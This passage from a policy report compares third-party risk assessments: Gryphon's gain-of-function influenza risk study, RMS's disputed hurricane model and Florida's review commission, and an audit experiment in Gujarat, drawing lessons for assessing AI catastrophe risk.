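Gryphon dealt with this problem by comparing risks instead of measuring them. It assumed that people have the same accidents equally often whatever pathogen they are handling. For example, a worker would overfill a centrifuge tube as often with natural flu as with altered flu. If both are handled in the same kind of laboratory, the unknown accident rate cancels out of the comparison.

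Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infection with a natural strain has a 0.4% chance of starting a pandemic that kills one million people, and that an infection with an altered strain has a 0.8% chance of starting one that kills five million. If each laboratory has one infection in a thousand years, the expected deaths per laboratory per year are 4 for the natural strain and 40 for the altered one. If each has one in a hundred thousand years, they are 0.04 and 0.4. The altered strain is ten times as dangerous whatever the infection rate, so the two experiments can be ranked without knowing that rate, but judging whether either is acceptable requires an estimate of it.

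Ritterson and Casagrande write that their client, NIH, asked for absolute risk, but that missing data forced them to provide relative risk instead. Their account is evidence against the suspicion that NIH preferred the relative measure because "ten times the risk of permitted research" sounds milder than a number of deaths. They also admit that the lack of absolute figures left the debate without an agreed baseline for acceptable risk.

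The result depends on the natural strain used for comparison. In its summary, Gryphon compared altered pandemic flu with the 1918 virus. It treated that virus as the most dangerous flu strain, but also as an acceptable risk because the government allowed research on it. The board's working group warned in its May 2016 draft that comparison with a less dangerous strain might have made the same experiments look riskier. Tom Inglesby, who led a health security centre, objected that the 1918 virus should not define acceptable risk. Casagrande replied that readers of the full report could choose any strain for comparison.

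Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech raised a more basic problem. A laboratory that doesn't do gain-of-function work has no chance of releasing a virus that exists only because of such work, so the relative increase in risk from a laboratory that does is infinite. No choice of natural comparator solves this.

Gryphon did include one rough absolute estimate. It assumed that 100 laboratories had worked mostly on seasonal flu for twenty years, and it knew of no infections in them. It calculated that if three infections had gone unreported, these laboratories would together cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz complains that such long intervals can make dangerous work sound safe. They correspond to a roughly 1% to 6% chance of a pandemic over fifty years.

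The assumption of three infections would be fairly cautious if every infection had been detected. If the true average were three per 2,000 laboratory-years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so a much higher rate would be unlikely. But detection is poor because, as Klotz points out, many flu infections cause few symptoms, and a worker who did fall ill would probably assume they had caught it from someone outside the laboratory. A record of no infections is therefore compatible with a considerably higher rate.

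### What Gryphon found

The table gives Gryphon's estimates of how likely a laboratory infection with each natural virus is, compared with seasonal flu. It also lists the changes that Gryphon estimated would noticeably raise the overall risk. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulations.

| Virus | Chance of infection relative to seasonal flu | Changes that would raise the overall risk |
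|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 1 | Easier spread, worse disease, evading immunity |
| Pandemic flu | 0.10 (0.07–0.15) | Resistance to antiviral drugs, in countries with large stocks of them |
| Bird flu | 0.43 (0.21–0.90), mostly infections of birds | Easier spread between people |
| SARS | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) | A modest increase in transmissibility |
| MERS | 0.01 (0.006–0.02) | A large increase in transmissibility |

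Seasonal flu has the highest figure because laboratories handle it with lighter precautions than the other viruses, which require extra containment. Handling altered seasonal flu under that extra containment might offset the danger added by the alteration, mostly because workers would have better respiratory protection.

Gryphon's most important finding was that a flu virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Every other combination of traits that Gryphon considered posed less risk than the 1918 virus. The finding was inconvenient for a funder of gain-of-function research, though it also implied that most such work was much less worrying.

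Gryphon also considered deliberate acts, such as a member of staff stealing a virus or an infected animal. An infection secretly given to a member of the public is much more likely to spread than one in a laboratory worker, because laboratory workers have health checks and isolation procedures. One such secret infection every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents. Gryphon concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

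The study described the benefits of gain-of-function research but did not quantify them. It found that some methods were essential for producing seasonal flu vaccines and that others helped scientists develop animal models of coronavirus disease. Because it did not estimate the probability of each benefit, nobody could subtract the risks from the benefits.

### Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude

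Fouchier defended the experiments, while Inglesby and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch were prominent critics of them. They disagree mainly about a few numbers in the same chain of estimates. Klotz's calculation for an altered bird flu helps show how much each number matters, and Lipsitch contributed to the part about unnoticed infections.

Klotz accepted most of Gryphon's figures. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15% per laboratory per year. He multiplied this by 0.03, assuming that laboratories would handle the altered virus as carefully as SARS, and then by the 0.4% chance of a pandemic. If a quarter of the world's population caught the virus and 5% of them died, about 90 million people would die. Multiplying those deaths by the combined probability gives an expected 16.4 deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz compares this with medical research, where no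 ethics committee would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year.

Klotz also thinks that this figure may be fifty times too low. Gryphon assumed that an infection would have to cause a local outbreak before it could cause a pandemic, but he argues that an infected researcher could start a pandemic directly. He may be right about a worker who mixes freely with other people, but Gryphon separated the steps partly because laboratories monitor and isolate exposed staff. On the other hand, Klotz's main estimate and his correction both use a pandemic probability for seasonal flu, to which many people have some immunity, even though the virus in question would be new to almost everyone.

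Fouchier raised the opposite objection. According to the minutes of the January meeting (NSABB, 2016), he argued that any absolute estimate was hypothetical because nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses. He also argued that Gryphon had ignored the additional protections in laboratories like his, which he said reduced the risk from "low to very low".

The table combines the values Klotz discusses with an invented hundredfold reduction for Fouchier's additional protections. The two sides might not accept every value in either column.

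| Assumption | Value giving a low estimate | Value giving a high estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory per year | 0.0045% | 0.15% | 33-fold |
| Effect of additional protections | 100 times fewer infections | None | 100-fold |
| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | 0.4% | 20% | 50-fold |
| Share of infected people who die | 0.5% | 60% | 120-fold |

If a quarter of the world's population becomes infected, combining the low values of the assumptions gives about 0.02 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and combining the high values gives about 330,000. The second figure is about twenty million times the first, although no single assumption changes the result by more than a factor of 120.

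Better accident records could settle much of the disagreement about the first two rows, but they would not help with the last. The World Health Organization's accepted death rate for natural H5N1 is 60%, while other scientists whom Klotz cites put it at a small fraction of 1%. Neither figure necessarily applies to an altered virus that has never infected a person. This uncertainty is also the hardest to reduce safely, because it concerns a virus that opponents don't want anyone to make.

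None of these four people was neutral. Fouchier had the most direct stake, because his own experiments had started the dispute and a permanent funding ban could have ended similar work. He could still have been right about his laboratory's precautions, which he knew better than his critics did. Klotz wanted a ban. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no such experiments at stake, but they had publicly argued that the work was too dangerous, so a low risk estimate would have embarrassed them.

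### Criticism of the evidence

Some of the most useful objections concerned Gryphon's sources. At the January meeting, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman asked whether Gryphon had spoken to researchers who avoid gain-of-function work. Corey Myer of Gryphon answered that all the interviewees did both kinds of research, and that requests to people who used only the alternatives had drawn little response. Much of Gryphon's information about laboratory practice therefore came from researchers whose funding depended on the government's decision. Even if they answered honestly, they may have overestimated the safety of their own work, as an AI developer's staff might.

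The same problem could affect the assessment of benefits. Inglesby thought Gryphon had overstated the benefits and mainly reported the opinions of supporters. Casagrande replied that Gryphon had tried to interview people on both sides. According to his slides, Gryphon contacted every author who had published an argument in the debate, then did its own investigation of each argument.

Klotz found it hard to trace the numbers in the accident chapter to their sources. He also criticised Gryphon for leaving out recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the accident figures the CDC had compiled from laboratories working with dangerous pathogens. NSABB's working group called the study "comprehensive, objective, reasonable", but found that Gryphon was not always clear about how reliable its interview evidence was. It added that Gryphon had considered only the types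 of laboratory that the US government traditionally funds. Relman worried about the other types, because laboratories with weaker safeguards can copy a method once scientists publish it.

Some critics thought Gryphon had been too lenient, but Kanta Subbarao, a scientist at NIH, thought it had overstated some risks, such as people's susceptibility to the 1918 virus, and understated the danger of not doing the research. Criticism from both directions makes it harder to argue that the study simply gave NIH what it wanted, though it doesn't show that Gryphon got the balance right.

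Casagrande told the board that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the assessment and should not be the basis for policy. A consultant who wanted to please a client could instead have presented the interval of up to 5,000 years as reassuring.

Kenneth Berns, a board member, acknowledged that NIH funded the research and had a vested interest in its continuation, and asked who else should oversee it. The law professor Alta Charo suggested that the White House science office could bring people together before funding decisions. Relman saw a conflict of interest in any institution that both funds and conducts such work, and Inglesby wanted funding only where a disinterested party could make a highly compelling case. These objections were mostly about who would decide, so hiring a more independent modeller would not have resolved them.

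### What the board and the government used

The board used the study mainly to decide which experiments needed special attention, and could not use it to set a numerical limit on risk. In January, its working group proposed that research be considered of concern only if the resulting pathogen would be highly transmissible, highly virulent and likely to resist control measures. Relman argued that resistance to control measures was irrelevant if the virus spread easily enough. By May, the working group had dropped resistance as a separate condition, but the transmissibility condition now required that the pathogen be "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread".

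The two remaining conditions closely resemble the combination that Gryphon identified as most dangerous. But Gryphon set its threshold at a 5% death rate, whereas the working group's summary gives no figure for "highly virulent". The working group treated differences of about twofold as too small to interpret and increases of five- to tenfold or more as substantial. It proposed an additional review before the government funded any research of concern, and concluded that some experiments should not go ahead.

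The board met on 24 May 2016 to finalise its advice. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and that December the Department of Health and Human Services adopted an oversight framework and ended the funding pause. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the department's definition of a potential pandemic pathogen again combined high transmissibility with high virulence. The framework set criteria for funding research that enhances such pathogens, and its definition of an enhanced pathogen excluded naturally occurring ones. Officials would judge experiments individually and decide how much risk was acceptable.

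*Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) still called for the government to make these reviews more transparent and to publish them in advance. The public could criticize Gryphon's draft before the policy existed, but that didn't commit officials to the same openness when they applied the policy.

Gryphon had less success in getting its missing data collected. Partly at its urging, the board recommended a national system for recording laboratory accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande also wanted the system to cover near misses, as aviation's reporting system does, because serious accidents are too rare to provide much data on their own. They complained in 2017 that the White House guidance did not address the gap. They suggested that $5 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the budget of NIH's infectious disease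 institute, would pay for substantial progress. Gryphon might well have won some of that money, but the resulting data would also have made its own estimates easier to test.

### Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon

Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April 2024 that it had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon, and that Gryphon's team would join the firm. It also mentioned Gryphon's experience in using AI for safety and security. Casagrande was at Deloitte when he reviewed GovAI's bioterrorism model, so he is a direct link between the 2016 study and later work on AI risk. The purchase doesn't show that Gryphon's former staff did Deloitte's grading and red-teaming for Anthropic, or that Deloitte used Gryphon's pandemic model in either.

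## Hurricane loss models used by insurers

Firms that model hurricanes for insurers can draw on records of more than a century of storms and decades of insurance claims, whereas Gryphon had almost no records of laboratory accidents. These firms also lease the same software to many insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), instead of building a model for one client. Even so, the best-known dispute about these models concerned a number that could not be determined from the data and that some clients stood to gain from.

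### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

According to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2006), insurers were slow to adopt the models, partly because the models predicted losses far larger than any on record. Hurricane Andrew sped up adoption when it struck Florida in 1992. Within hours, the modelling firm AIR estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, an unprecedented sum. The eventual industry estimate was $15.5 billion.

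A hurricane model works in four steps. The modeller first simulates a large number of storms, with tracks and strengths based on the historical record, and gives each an annual rate. For each storm, the software then calculates the wind at every insured property, adjusting for the surrounding terrain. Next, it converts wind into damage, using curves that differ by type of building. Finally, it applies the terms of the insurance policy. If a storm does 20% damage to a house insured for $400,000, and the owner bears the first $8,000, the insurer pays $72,000. The insurer supplies the list of properties and policy terms, and the modeller supplies most of the other inputs.

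Adding up the payments gives one loss per storm. Here is an invented example with only three storms:

| Storm | Annual rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | With every rate 40% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.02 | $50 million | $1 million | $1.4 million |
| Severe | 0.01 | $200 million | $2 million | $2.8 million |
| Extreme | 0.002 | $1 billion | $2 million | $2.8 million |
| Average annual loss | | | $5 million | $7 million |

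The average annual loss is the part of the premium that pays for hurricane losses in the long run, before expenses and profit. Raising every storm's annual rate by 40% raises the average annual loss by 40%, from $5 million to $7 million, even though the storms, houses and damage curves are unchanged.

The amount of money an insurer needs to survive a bad year can change much more abruptly. Suppose a rating agency wants the insurer to be able to pay any loss that occurs more often than once in 400 years. At the original rates, the extreme storm comes once in 500 years, so the insurer needs $200 million. At the higher rates, it comes about once in 360 years, so the insurer needs $1 billion. Real models include far more storms, so the requirement changes more smoothly, but a modest change in frequency can still greatly increase the capital an insurer needs.

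### Four scientists in Bermuda

In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) met four climate and hurricane scientists in a Bermuda hotel. The meeting lasted four hours, according to *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010). RMS asked how many more hurricanes would form between 2006 and 2010, how many would reach land, how many would strike the Caribbean, and how long the trend would last. The scientists gave four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS averaged them. The expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States rose 43%, from 0.63 to 0.90 a year.

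One of the four, Jim Elsner of Florida State University, wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested that activity would shift north towards the Carolinas. He told St. John that the facilitator had said there was no time for it. RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida.

RMS announced the change in March 2006. It raised modelled losses in Florida and along the Gulf coast by 40%, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006). PropertyCasualty360's *Fla., Gulf Hurricane Losses to Jump 40%, RMS Says* (2006) reports that RMS put the increase in the frequency of major hurricanes at "more than 30 percent". That is less than the 43% implied by St. John's figures, perhaps because RMS had also updated the historical average to include the 2005 season.

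In Institutional Investor's *RMS estimates 40% increase in modelled hurricane losses*, Robert Muir-Wood, RMS's chief researcher, explains that the company used outsiders because the five-year view would have been "less credible if we said it on our own". According to the same article, one of the four scientists, Mark Saunders, provided hurricane forecasts to a reinsurance broker. The scientists added credibility to the new rates, but RMS had chosen the scientists, set the questions and decided how to combine their answers.

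### The effect on premiums

Insurers and reinsurers acted before RMS had finished the model. In December 2005, A.M. Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, adopted the five-year view for its stress test. To pass, an insurer had to be able to survive two consecutive hurricanes of a size expected once in a hundred years. St. John calculates that the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. By January 2006, at least six reinsurers were pricing with the new figures, although RMS did not release the model until May. State Farm raised its estimate of potential hurricane losses by $1.5 billion, which forced it to buy more reinsurance from its parent company and led to a 47% rate increase for its Florida customers.

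St. John's other articles on the Florida market, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Paige St. John* (2011), report that the average home premium in Florida rose by 80% in 2006, and premiums near the coast by as much as 300%. The price of reinsurance rose from $9.90 to $20 per $100 of cover.

RMS's model can't explain all of this price increase. If reinsurers had raised their prices by only 40%, in line with modelled losses, $9.90 would have become about $13.90. Eight hurricanes had hit Florida in two years, which would have pushed up prices under any model. Several reinsurers also held back cover so that they could sell it later for more. The chairman of Axis Capital told investors, "We held back capacity." But RMS's new rates probably made the shortage worse, because insurers that had to satisfy A.M. Best needed to buy more reinsurance just when sellers were offering less.

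### Whether RMS gave its clients the answer they wanted

Critics suspected that RMS had helped its clients justify higher prices. According to St. John, the company was under pressure to abandon the long-term average even before Katrina. Some reinsurers wanted confirmation that global warming had increased the danger, and others in the industry wanted a short-term forecast that would attract investors.

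The strongest evidence for the suspicion is how the industry responded to a later reduction. In October 2008, a new panel's answers lowered the expected number of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8 a year, which removed more than a third of the original increase. RMS publicly described the result as "consistent" with earlier findings. It gave clients the lower numbers in a confidential report the following April, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts. An RMS vice president denied that the company had publicised the increase more eagerly than the decrease. But a reinsurance broker, John DeMartini, said many companies had been quick to adopt the near-term view when it raised loss estimates and "didn't commit to sticking with it through reductions".

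The clients' interests differed, however. A reinsurer could charge more, while a Florida insurer had to pay more for reinsurance and then persuade regulators to let it pass on the cost. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) asked regulators to investigate possible collusion, but what happened can be explained without it. If clients readily accept revisions in one direction and ignore those in the other, the figure used in the market will be biased even if the modeller's forecasts are not. AI developers, unlike reinsurers, benefit from low estimates.

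Some of the critics also had commercial interests. AIR and Eqecat, both competitors of RMS, argued that the science was too weak to justify heavily promoting a five-year view, though both later produced their own versions. AIR warned clients that it considered only its long-term model credible. Elsner had missed a second RMS meeting because of an affiliation with one of RMS's competitors, according to Digital Insurance's *RMS Reacts to Charges of Faulty Cat Models*.

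### RMS's defence

RMS replied to Elsner that all four scientists, including him, had signed off on the result. Elsner disputed that there had been a formal, structured debate. "We were just winging it," he told St. John. Both accounts could be true, since a scientist can accept an average without having much confidence in the process that produced it.

The scientific case for moving away from the long-term average was respectable. *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period* (Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat) points to a marked increase in Atlantic hurricanes since 1995, especially the strongest ones, and links it to warmer seas. Using a long-term average means assuming that the next five years will resemble the past century. If the climate has changed, that assumption will bias the estimate, just as a bad expert panel would. RMS (2007) also told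 regulators that expert elicitation was an established way to assess earthquake, volcanic and nuclear risks, and that independent experts were best placed to make judgements under deep uncertainty.

RMS improved the process after 2005. In October 2006 it showed seven scientists a range of statistical models, and they supported a projection very similar to the first (Claims Journal, 2006). The 2007 panel left the rates unchanged, with average losses still 40% above the long-term figure, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Estimates Hurricane Activity Rates to Be Above Average for 2008-12* (2007). For the 2008 meeting, RMS brought in Tony O'Hagan, a British statistician who specialised in eliciting expert opinion. He gave each of the seven scientists 30 tiddlywinks to distribute among 39 models according to how much they trusted each.

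One of the seven, Roger Pielke of the University of Colorado, thought the 39 models were "biased upwards". He later replaced the panel's choices with random numbers and got nearly the same forecast. When seven people spread their support over 39 models, their weighted average will usually be close to the simple average of the models, whoever the people are. The forecast therefore depended largely on which models were on the list. Another panellist, Judith Curry, thought all the models were wrong, but she could only distribute her tiddlywinks among them. Running the elicitation better doesn't help much if the client's modeller has already chosen the options.

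### Eleven hurricanes forecast, four observed

The 2006 model implied that at least 11 hurricanes would strike the United States by the end of 2010, most of them in Florida. Four did, and none hit Florida. RMS said a single five-year lull did not disprove its view.

A rough calculation supports RMS on this narrow point. If hurricanes arrive independently and the expected number is 11, the chance of four or fewer is 1.5%. But four would also have been unusual under a lower forecast. If the long-term average implied nine, a figure chosen for illustration, the chance of four or fewer would be 5.5%. Exactly four landfalls are about 3.3 times as likely under the lower forecast, so someone who had thought the two forecasts equally plausible should afterwards have given the lower one a probability of about 77%. This is useful evidence but not proof, and hurricanes tend to cluster in active and quiet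 years, which would weaken it further.

The evidence against the claim of scientific consensus is stronger. By 2010, two of the original four scientists no longer supported the estimates they had helped to produce, and neither did two scientists from later panels. That autumn, RMS dropped the expert panels from its method.

### How regulators responded

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of US state regulators, held a hearing on catastrophe models in September 2007. The agenda in Colodny Fass' *NAIC Property & Casualty Insurance (C) Committee Public Hearing Regarding Catastrophe Modeling* (2007) included how to regulate modellers, whether a shorter period of experience was appropriate, and whether to develop a public model. Florida's insurance commissioner, Kevin McCarty, had said he did not expect the planned hearings to lead to new regulation, according to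 PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Sets Hearings to Examine Cat Models* (2007).

In Florida, insurers can use a catastrophe model to justify residential insurance rates only if a state panel, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, has found it acceptable. RMS submitted its five-year model in 2007. The commission's reviewers concluded in a draft report that the model's new rates failed tests of credibility and bias, and questioned how RMS had picked its four scientists and why there were so few. RMS withdrew the model after learning that the reviewers planned to reject it. Its chief executive, Hemant Shah, later accused Florida of suppressing a credible view of risk "so pricing can be more affordable".

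Shah's point about incentives was reasonable, because Florida's politicians want cheap insurance. But the reviewers' objections to the panel would have been just as strong if RMS had forecast fewer hurricanes.

### Inside a proprietary model

The legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. The Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out its procedures. Its twelve seats are for people with different interests in the result, including the state's consumer advocate, the head of its insurer of last resort, an actuary from a private insurer, and academic experts in statistics, meteorology and engineering. The state pays for the Commission's work. Members must withdraw from a decision that would directly benefit them or their associates financially, although the rules allow for the more general conflicts that people with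 this expertise will have.

The Commission revises its standards every two years. They fall into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how wind damages buildings), actuarial and computing. A modeller has to show, for example, that its storm frequencies fit the historical record and that its model can reproduce known losses. The modeller must also analyse which inputs most affect the results. One test compares the model with claims from Citizens, the state-run insurer, so the modeller can't choose claims that favour its model for that test.

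The Professional Team, a group of outside specialists under contract to the state, does much of the detailed checking. In 2025 it had eleven members, with three in meteorology and two each in statistics, computing, actuarial work and engineering. The team visits the modeller's offices and examines confidential material there. Commission members may watch and question the modeller, but they may not discuss the model with one another during the visit or contact the modeller or the team privately at other times.

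At first, modellers would not reveal trade secrets at public meetings that their competitors could attend, so in 2005 the legislature allowed closed sessions for discussing them. The state records these sessions, but the modeller keeps control of the documents and collects everyone's notes at the end. Members can't vote in a closed session, so they return to a public meeting, discuss each standard, and vote by roll call while a court reporter takes a transcript. The Professional Team also comments at the public meeting on whether the model meets each standard.

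AI developers also cite confidentiality as a reason to limit outside access. Florida's arrangement lets reviewers see the confidential parts of a model without publishing them, and leaves a public record of who voted for what. The public can't check the confidential evidence, so it has to trust the reviewers, but the modeller doesn't select or pay them.

The system also needs enough qualified people. When the Commission published its standards in November 2025, five of its twelve seats were vacant: those for experts in meteorology, statistics, computer design and insurance finance, and for the private insurer's actuary. The state's Chief Financial Officer appoints all five. The seven remaining members were the minimum that must be present for the Commission to make a decision.

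### What acceptance certifies

Once the Commission accepts a model, insurers may not adjust it in a rate filing, so they cannot add their own upward correction to its results. The Commission also finds accepted models accurate and reliable, but it defines both words narrowly. To count as accurate, a model must meet the current standards, which are meant to ensure scientifically acceptable projections, but it need not match known facts exactly. To count as reliable, it must give statistically similar results on repeated use, without known bias.

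Acceptance means that qualified reviewers examined a particular version of a model and found that it met published standards for residential losses in Florida. It doesn't guarantee that the model will predict next year's losses correctly, or show that the model is better than its rivals. It also doesn't show that an insurer entered the right properties or charged a fair price. Under the 2023 standards, the Commission accepted models from six organisations, and two accepted models can estimate different losses for the same house.

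One of the six is a public model, which Florida's insurance regulator uses to check companies' rate filings. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* requires insurers to supply loss data for it and subjects it to the same review as the commercial models. This gives the regulator a second estimate that no insurer or modelling firm controls, although the model may share scientific assumptions with the others.

Florida's rules covered insurers' rate filings but not the models that reinsurers in Bermuda used to set their prices. RMS could withdraw its five-year model from review in Florida while reinsurers went on using it and Florida insurers paid the resulting prices. The public record is also incomplete. The Commission's list of accepted models shows continuous approvals for RMS since 1997, including under the 2006 and 2007 standards, presumably for versions with long-term rates. The list omits withdrawn models,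 so readers can't tell from it that reviewers had been about to reject one.

### Actuaries who rely on someone else's model

An actuary who uses a hurricane model usually can't judge the meteorology. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021) describes what American actuaries should do about this. It covers models of rare, severe events, including terrorist attacks and pandemics, so it could well apply to an actuary who used a model of AI-assisted bioterrorism.

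The actuary should understand the basic parts of the model and decide whether it suits the purpose, but doesn't need to be an expert in meteorology. The actuary should consider whether the model's builders are experts in the relevant field, how far other experts have reviewed it, whether those experts disagree about anything important, and whether the model has met any official standards. The actuary should also check the results, perhaps by comparing them with another model's results or with past events, or by testing how they respond to different inputs. Under these rules, an actuary using RMS's 2006 rates would have had to consider the scientists' disagreement.

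Three other standards fill in the details:

| Standard | Subject | Its part when an actuary relies on others |
|---|---|---|
| No. 23 | Data quality | Guides the choice and use of data, including data that others supply |
| No. 38 | Catastrophe models | Sets the checks on models built by experts, and overrides No. 56 if they conflict |
| No. 41 | Communications | Governs how the actuary discloses reliance on others, and any disclaimer of responsibility for their assumptions |
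| No. 56 | Models in general | Applies alongside No. 38, which borrows its wording on models that experts built |

An actuary who used an AI developer's uplift figure could disclose that they had relied on the developer and disclaim responsibility for the figure. Readers would know its source, but the disclosure would not make the figure more likely to be right.

The rules also leave some room for shallow work. An actuary may rely on experts even to judge whether other experts have reviewed the model properly, provided the report discloses this. The rules state only that the actuary "should consider" documentation. No. 38 doesn't require anyone to reveal confidential information, and it doesn't apply to an actuary who only builds a catastrophe model. It also doesn't restrict who may hire the actuary. This matters particularly when an independent actuary reports on a transfer of policies between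 insurers.

### Decades of claims and no AI catastrophes

Moody's RMS, as the company is now called, says it has validated its North Atlantic models against thousands of measurements of wind and storm surge and more than $300 billion of industry losses over more than 25 years. The company sells these models, but outsiders can test much of its claim because insurers, weather services and rival modellers also have records. They can also test each part of a model separately, using wind measurements to check the simulated wind and insurance claims to check the damage curves.

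Even the frequency of major hurricanes, the subject of the RMS dispute, is fairly well known as a historical average. At 0.63 a year, about 76 would have struck the United States in 120 years. If the storms were independent and the underlying rate constant, chance alone would give an uncertainty range of roughly 0.49 to 0.77 a year. RMS's figure of 0.90 was outside that range, so the dispute was about whether the historical record, which both sides accepted, was still a good guide.

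Nobody can estimate the rate of AI catastrophes this way, because none have occurred and, at the rates discussed earlier, even a decade without one would provide little evidence about the rate. Hurricane claims also come from many insurers rather than from a single company whose own risk is being estimated.

Some of Florida's tests would still work without any record of losses:

| Test of a hurricane model | Equivalent for a model of AI catastrophe |
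|---|---|
| Reproduce the losses from past storms | None, though cybercrime models could use past losses from ordinary attacks |
| Match the historical frequency of storms | None |
| Show which inputs most affect the result | Possible now |
| Give results that change in a logical direction, such as lower insured losses with higher deductibles | Possible now, for example by checking that stronger safeguards never raise the estimated risk |
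| Trace changes to code and data | Possible if the modeller keeps records |

A logical test might have detected that narrower ranges lowered some of SaferAI's risk estimates. None of the remaining tests would detect an error in a developer's uplift figure.

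## What happens when the assessed firm chooses and pays the assessor

Florida pays for its own reviews of hurricane models, so a modeller can't choose a lenient reviewer. In most markets the firm under assessment hires the assessor, who may then skew the result to keep the client. This is usually hard to prove, because nobody knows what the same assessor would have reported under another arrangement. Four economists tested for it in an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

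### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. A team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends its report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

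The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could close a plant that submitted no audit.

The price of an audit suggested that the rules weren't working. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants in the study that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use in enforcement and barely read them. The plants sued to have the requirement scrapped on the grounds that the board never followed up, but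 they lost.

### The new rules

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small margin. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they did not compete for work with the auditors they checked.

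In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

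### False reports and real emissions

The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit across all pollutants, worked out from the researchers' regression estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance and made a favourable report much more informative. Under the old rules, at most 66% of the readings that auditors reported as within the limit actually were. Since 56% of all readings were within the limit, a regulator learned very little from a favourable report. Under the new rules, the maximum was 92%. Both maximums assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit.

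Under the old rules, auditors often reported readings just under the limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit. A reading just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously good. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of plants in that range, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so false reporting fell a lot but did not stop.

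Nine of the 42 audit firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Within these firms, reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms signing up for the new system. The within-firm estimate for the difference between reported levels and back-checks was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

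About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The result depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers give reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine.

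Compliance with the limit hardly improved, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the board's own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of its responses. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10%. Honest auditing would probably not have made Gujarat's rivers much cleaner if the board had never punished anyone.

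### Which parts of the package worked

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks each achieved. The researchers judged the sample too small to test them separately.

The evidence on two components, the accuracy bonus and back-checks, is weaker. During 2009, reported pollution under the new rules was falling, probably because plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, provided that nothing else changed for that group then. The evidence on back-checks is tentative. Auditors who had recently had one reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, but not at plants under the new ones. These auditors may have realised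 that checks could now happen under the old rules too.

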